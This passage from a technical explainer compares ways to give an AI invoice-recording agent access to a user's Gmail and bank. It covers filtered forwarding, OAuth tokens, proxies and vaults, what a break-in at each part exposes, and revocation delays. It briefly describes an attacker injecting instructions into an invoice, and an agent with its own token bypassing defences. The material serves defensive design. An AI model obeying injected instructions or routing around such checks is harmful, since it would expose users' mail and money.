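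| Use the account from his own computer | Works with a stolen bearer token | Fails, if the proxy accepts requests only from the agent's sandbox |
| Continue after Mara stops the agent | Works until the token expires or the provider revokes it | Fails |
| Make a call that the developer's rules forbid | Works if the token permits it | Fails, if every route goes through the rules |

The factors in the second and third rows often determine how bad an incident becomes, as Cline found when it failed to revoke a publishing token. Even if the token is kept outside the runtime, Mara can't recover what the attacker has already taken.

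The last row answers the objection more directly, because the other defences in this section work only if the agent can't bypass them. An agent with its own Gmail token could call Gmail directly and skip CaMeL's interpreter, the shared spending record and the rule against sending after reading. Separation lets the developer put these defences where the agent's requests have to pass through them, though it doesn't help them identify which requests are harmful.

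## Push channels and delegated access compared on one task

A manipulated agent can only leak or misuse the mail it can reach, and that depends mostly on how the mail gets to it. Over a 30-day month, an agent that records Mara's invoices could have access to any of these amounts:

- With a filter that forwards only the invoices: 4 × 30 = 120 messages.
- With blanket forwarding: up to 60 × 30 = 1,800 messages, or fewer if some are spam.
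- With permission to read the whole mailbox: up to 40,000 + 1,800 = 41,800 messages, if she deletes nothing.

The task needs the same 120 messages in every case. Forwarding exposes no messages at first and a few more each day, while read permission exposes 40,000 messages before the first new invoice arrives.

These figures count the messages somebody could read. Delegated access exposes about 348 times as many (41,800 against 120), but that doesn't necessarily make it 348 times as dangerous. Most of the extra messages may be newsletters, and one password-reset link could do more damage than all of them. The figures also leave out how many people can send text to the agent. Blanket forwarding lets everyone who emails Mara do so, while the filter allows only the three suppliers and anyone who impersonates them. An agent with read permission sees only what its searches return, but a search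 for "invoice" can return a stranger's message.

A program between the agent and Gmail could enforce the same filter and limit the agent to 120 of the 41,800 messages. If it also let the agent read the suppliers' old invoices, and invoices were as common in the old mail as in the new, the agent could read about 2,790 messages in total. But the program would still hold a token for the whole mailbox, so a break-in to the program would expose all 41,800. With filtered forwarding, no part of the developer's system can reach more than the 120 messages.

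### What each route can do

| | Filtered forwarding | Permission to read the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| History | Nothing from before the filter | All 40,000 old messages |
| Freshness | New invoices within seconds of reaching the agent's mailbox | Current whenever the agent searches |
| Missed invoices | Lost unless Mara notices | A later search can find them |
| Replies in Mara's name | No | Only with an additional sending permission |
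| Set-up for Mara | One confirmed address and three filters | One consent screen |
| Provider support | Any mail host that can forward by sender | A mail host with a suitable API |
| Follow-up questions | The agent has to ask Mara | The agent can search again |

Freshness hardly matters for invoices, which are usually due in days or weeks, but missed invoices are a bigger problem. If a supplier starts billing from a new address, its invoices no longer match the filter, and neither the agent nor the developer's server can detect the missing ones. Mara can check at the end of the month by searching Gmail, including the spam folder, for the three suppliers and comparing the count with the agent's records. If Gmail shows 120 invoices and the agent has recorded 118, she forwards the other two by hand. With read permission, the developer's server could run this check every night.

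Delegated access is easier for Mara to set up but harder for the developer. Nylas recommends forwarding partly because it avoids the verification Google requires for apps that request restricted permissions, such as reading mail. According to Google, refresh tokens also expire after seven days while an app is still in testing, so Mara would have to reconnect it four times in a 30-day month. A developer building a first version for a few customers may find forwarding quicker overall, even though each customer has to change her Gmail settings.

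### Choosing the plan before the permissions

Forwarding gives the agent enough to record invoices, but not enough to answer Mara when she asks why a supplier's price went up since last year. Read permission lets the agent answer her, but it also gives access to 41,680 messages that the agent doesn't need for the daily recording.

Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting permissions should start with the choice of plan. A system can find the smallest set of permissions for a plan and still grant too much, because another plan would have needed less. They would have the agent look for a plan π such that:

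π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions a plan needs, and G is what the user has already granted. If the plan is to search Mara's mailbox for today's invoices, the agent needs at least `gmail.readonly`. It can record the same invoices with no Gmail permission if it waits for forwarded copies instead.

No good plan for answering the question about the price fits within the filter. Zhou and Zhang suggest that in this case the system propose a limited extension, accept a reduced result or ask the user for clarification. If the agent needs only last year's invoice, the best extension is for Mara to find it and forward it by hand, which takes her a minute and exposes one more message. If the agent may need 200 old messages, temporary read access makes more sense than forwarding them one at a time.

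They also suggest authorizing a limited search first, because finding the right data can require less access than using it. With `gmail.metadata`, the agent could identify the relevant messages from their headers, and Mara could forward only those. The agent would see the sender and subject of every message in her account, but not the body. Whether that is better than full access to one supplier's mail depends on what she most wants to keep private.

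Delegated access can be temporary. Google lets users share some kinds of data as a one-time copy or for 30 or 180 days. If Google doesn't offer Mara this option for her mail, she can connect Gmail for an evening and remove the connection afterward. The agent that searches the mailbox should have no way to send anything out, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### A mixed design for Mara's month

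For her three regular tasks, Mara can use a different route for each:

1. Three Gmail filters forward the invoices to the agent's address. The developer's server passes the PDFs to the agent, which submits the supplier, invoice number, amount and account number for each. The server rejects an invoice number it has already recorded.
2. When the agent notices the charge for a third licence, it proposes a question to the supplier. The template program described earlier sends it from the agent's address, with Mara copied in. The message asks the supplier to send the corrected invoice to Mara, so that it reaches the agent through the filter and she has the original for her tax records.
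3. The server keeps the disputed invoice off the payment list until the correction arrives. Otherwise Mara could pay both versions.
4. For the 240-euro invoice, the server compares the account number with the one Mara has saved for that supplier. If they match, it starts the transfer through a licensed payment company, and Mara approves or refuses it in her bank's app.

The agent never has a credential for Gmail or the bank, and the developer doesn't need a Gmail token either. If Mara pays one invoice a day and takes 15 seconds to approve each payment, she spends seven and a half minutes a month on approvals. She doesn't have to approve the 120 records one by one, because she can correct a wrong record later.

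An attacker who takes over one supplier's mailbox and hides an instruction in an invoice can still falsify a record, trigger a pointless question, or make the agent propose a payment to his own account. The server will detect that the account number is new, and the bank's app will show it to Mara.

But this attacker can succeed without an injected instruction, by sending an ordinary-looking invoice with his account number and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent would read the invoice correctly and propose the payment as written. Mara's best defence is to call the supplier on a number she already has, a check she should have been making even before she used an agent.

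The mixed design also involves more companies than a single Gmail token would. Nylas stores the forwarded invoices, and the payment company learns about the transfers. Each can see much less than a developer with a token for the whole mailbox, but Mara has more companies to check and more connections to close later. For someone who asks questions about old mail every day, delegated access through a tool that limits each search would probably be less trouble.

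### What a break-in at each part would allow

The designs also differ in whom Mara has to trust. This table shows what an attacker could do after taking over each part. The intermediary is the server, vault or proxy that handles the data or the credential for the agent.

| Design | Agent | Intermediary | Account provider | Mara's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered forwarding | Falsify records and misuse the forwarded invoices | Read, change or invent forwarded invoices | Read all her mail and change what it forwards | Forward all her mail to the attacker |
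| Agent's own account | Send misleading messages within its limits | Write to anyone as the agent | Read and send the agent's mail | Share more of her files with the agent |
| OAuth token in the agent runtime | Give the attacker everything the token permits | Use the refresh token to get new access tokens | Use her account without a token | Approve broader grants |
| Token vault with separate tool code | Misuse the tools it can call | Use every grant in the vault | Use her account without a token | Connect more accounts |
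| Credential proxy or tool server | Make any request the rules allow | Copy the credentials and ignore the rules | Use her account without the credential | Change the rules, if she manages them there |
| Cloud browser | Do anything the logged-in session allows | Copy the password and the cookie | Use her account without a login | Record the password as she types it |
| Payment approved through SUDP | Propose a misleading payment | Copy the bank key during an approved payment and then pay anyone | Move money without her approval | Show her one payment while her passkey signs another |
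| Payment approved in the bank's app | Propose a misleading payment | Propose false payments for her to approve | Move money without her approval | Show her false details |

None of the designs protects Mara from the account provider. Her mail host stores her mail and her bank controls her money, so she had to trust both before she used an agent.

The two designs differ most in how much mail an intruder could reach by breaking into the intermediary. If the developer has 5,000 customers like Mara, a month of filtered forwarding puts 600,000 invoices on the developer's systems. A vault with read permission for the same customers would give an intruder access to 209 million messages, though it may well have better security than a small developer's server.

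The last column applies to Mara whichever design she chooses, because an attacker on her laptop can usually read her mail in the browser without using the agent. The seven properties Yu and colleagues define for SUDP don't cover a compromised user device, and neither do most of the other designs. It still matters where the intermediary runs. In SUDP the intermediary is called the custodian, and it can be a hosted service, a proxy on the user's computer or part of the computer's operating system. If it runs on Mara's laptop, one break-in there gives the attacker the powers in both columns. If she approves payments on her phone and the custodian runs elsewhere, malware on the laptop can neither change what the phone displays nor read the bank key.

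### How quickly access ends

Mara will want to disconnect the agent at some point, either because she no longer uses it or because something has gone wrong. What that stops depends on the design:

| Action | What it stops | How long it takes | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a forwarding filter | Copies of later messages | No delay given in Google's instructions | Links and codes in messages already forwarded |
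| Revoke a refresh token | New access tokens | Usually quick, but some servers may learn of it late | Possibly an access token already issued |
| Wait for an access token to expire | Use of that token | Often an hour, up to 28 hours in some Microsoft sessions | The refresh token, unless somebody revokes it |
| Remove a proxy rule | Later requests through the proxy | Depends on when the proxy loads the change | The credential itself, wherever else a copy exists |

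Google doesn't state how soon a deleted filter stops forwarding, so Mara can ask the developer to confirm that the next invoice doesn't arrive at the agent's address. The developer can't delete her filters, but can close that address so that later copies can't be delivered.

Either Mara or the developer can end an OAuth grant. Mara can remove the app on the page where Google lists apps linked to her account. The developer can send the token to the provider with a request to cancel it, which a well-built app would do when she closes her account with it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines this request. A provider that follows the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but is only advised to do the same for access tokens. A service that receives a token and checks only its signature and expiry date won't detect the cancellation unless the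 authorization server can notify it.

### Measured delays at Microsoft

Microsoft has built such a notification system, called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or revokes a user's sessions, the login service notifies mail, file storage and some other services, which then reject that user's tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately, but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

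Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports independent tests by the security company ERNW. File storage and Teams usually rejected revoked tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which many outside apps use to reach this data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. The testers measured each combination of service and event only three times, so the results are a rough guide.

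Suppose the bookkeepers at Mara's client use Microsoft for their mail. An attacker steals an access token issued at 9:00, and an administrator revokes the user's sessions at 9:05. Exchange would probably stop accepting the token by about 9:10. An ordinary token, which revocation doesn't cut short, could work until 10:30, because ERNW found lifetimes of up to 90 minutes. At the 13 messages a second from the earlier example, an attacker could copy 3,900 messages in the five minutes after the revocation, more than 30 times as many as a month of filtered forwarding exposes.

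The protection also has large gaps. ERNW found support for it in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect, and other companies' services can't adopt it directly. Tokens are protected only if the app requests that protection, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, unless the refresh token works only on the user's device. Revoking the refresh token prevents more of these requests, but an ordinary access token the thief already has may work until it expires.

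Microsoft lets protected tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on notifications to end them early. If no notification came, a token issued at 9:00 could work until 13:00 the next day. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. A company can avoid them by setting how often its users must sign in again.

Microsoft's list of events covers changes to the whole account, such as a new password or the revocation of all the user's refresh tokens, but not the withdrawal of one app's access. Someone who only disconnects the agent may have to wait for its last access token to expire. If the agent has been compromised, the administrator should revoke all of that user's sessions, though the user will then have to log in again on other devices. Revoking sessions also helps when a bookkeeper leaves the finance group, because a change in group membership can otherwise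 take up to a day to reach every service.

Even within one company, the delay can depend on the service. Wong (2025) writes that people could keep using Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code, for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their account. Microsoft was adding continuous access evaluation to shorten that time.

Removing a proxy rule may be faster, since the developer controls the proxy and no notification has to reach another company. The next request fails once the proxy loads the new rules, which requires a restart if the proxy reads them only at startup. A request that has already passed through will still reach the provider. If anyone may have copied the credential, the developer also has to replace it at the provider.

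### Copies and actions that survive

Zhou and Zhang describe what revocation can still prevent at each stage. It can block future reads, but the workflow may already have stored data from earlier ones. Revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request already submitted, so the service that received it has to stop it. Once a message has reached its recipient, nobody can recall the information in it.

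When Mara deletes the filters, the 120 invoices already forwarded stay in the agent's mailbox. Nylas's free plan removes mail after 30 days, so the last copy could remain there for a month after she leaves. The developer's server may also have copies in its records, logs and backups. Delegated access has the same problem. Google warns users that they may have to ask a company to delete data it has already copied, and that deletion may not be quick or automatic.

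Removing the agent's access to Mara's mail doesn't stop actions that may already be queued, such as an unsent question to a supplier on the developer's server or a transfer her bank has scheduled for Friday. It also doesn't show whether a transfer that timed out went through, so Mara should check her bank account.

When she cancels the service for ordinary reasons, she should first stop the developer's queue and cancel any scheduled transfers at the bank. Then she should delete the three filters, remove any app connections and ask the developer and Nylas to delete their copies. If she asked for deletion while the filters were still active, the next invoice would create a new copy. In a break-in, she should cut off access first, because an attacker could keep copying mail while she worked through the queue.
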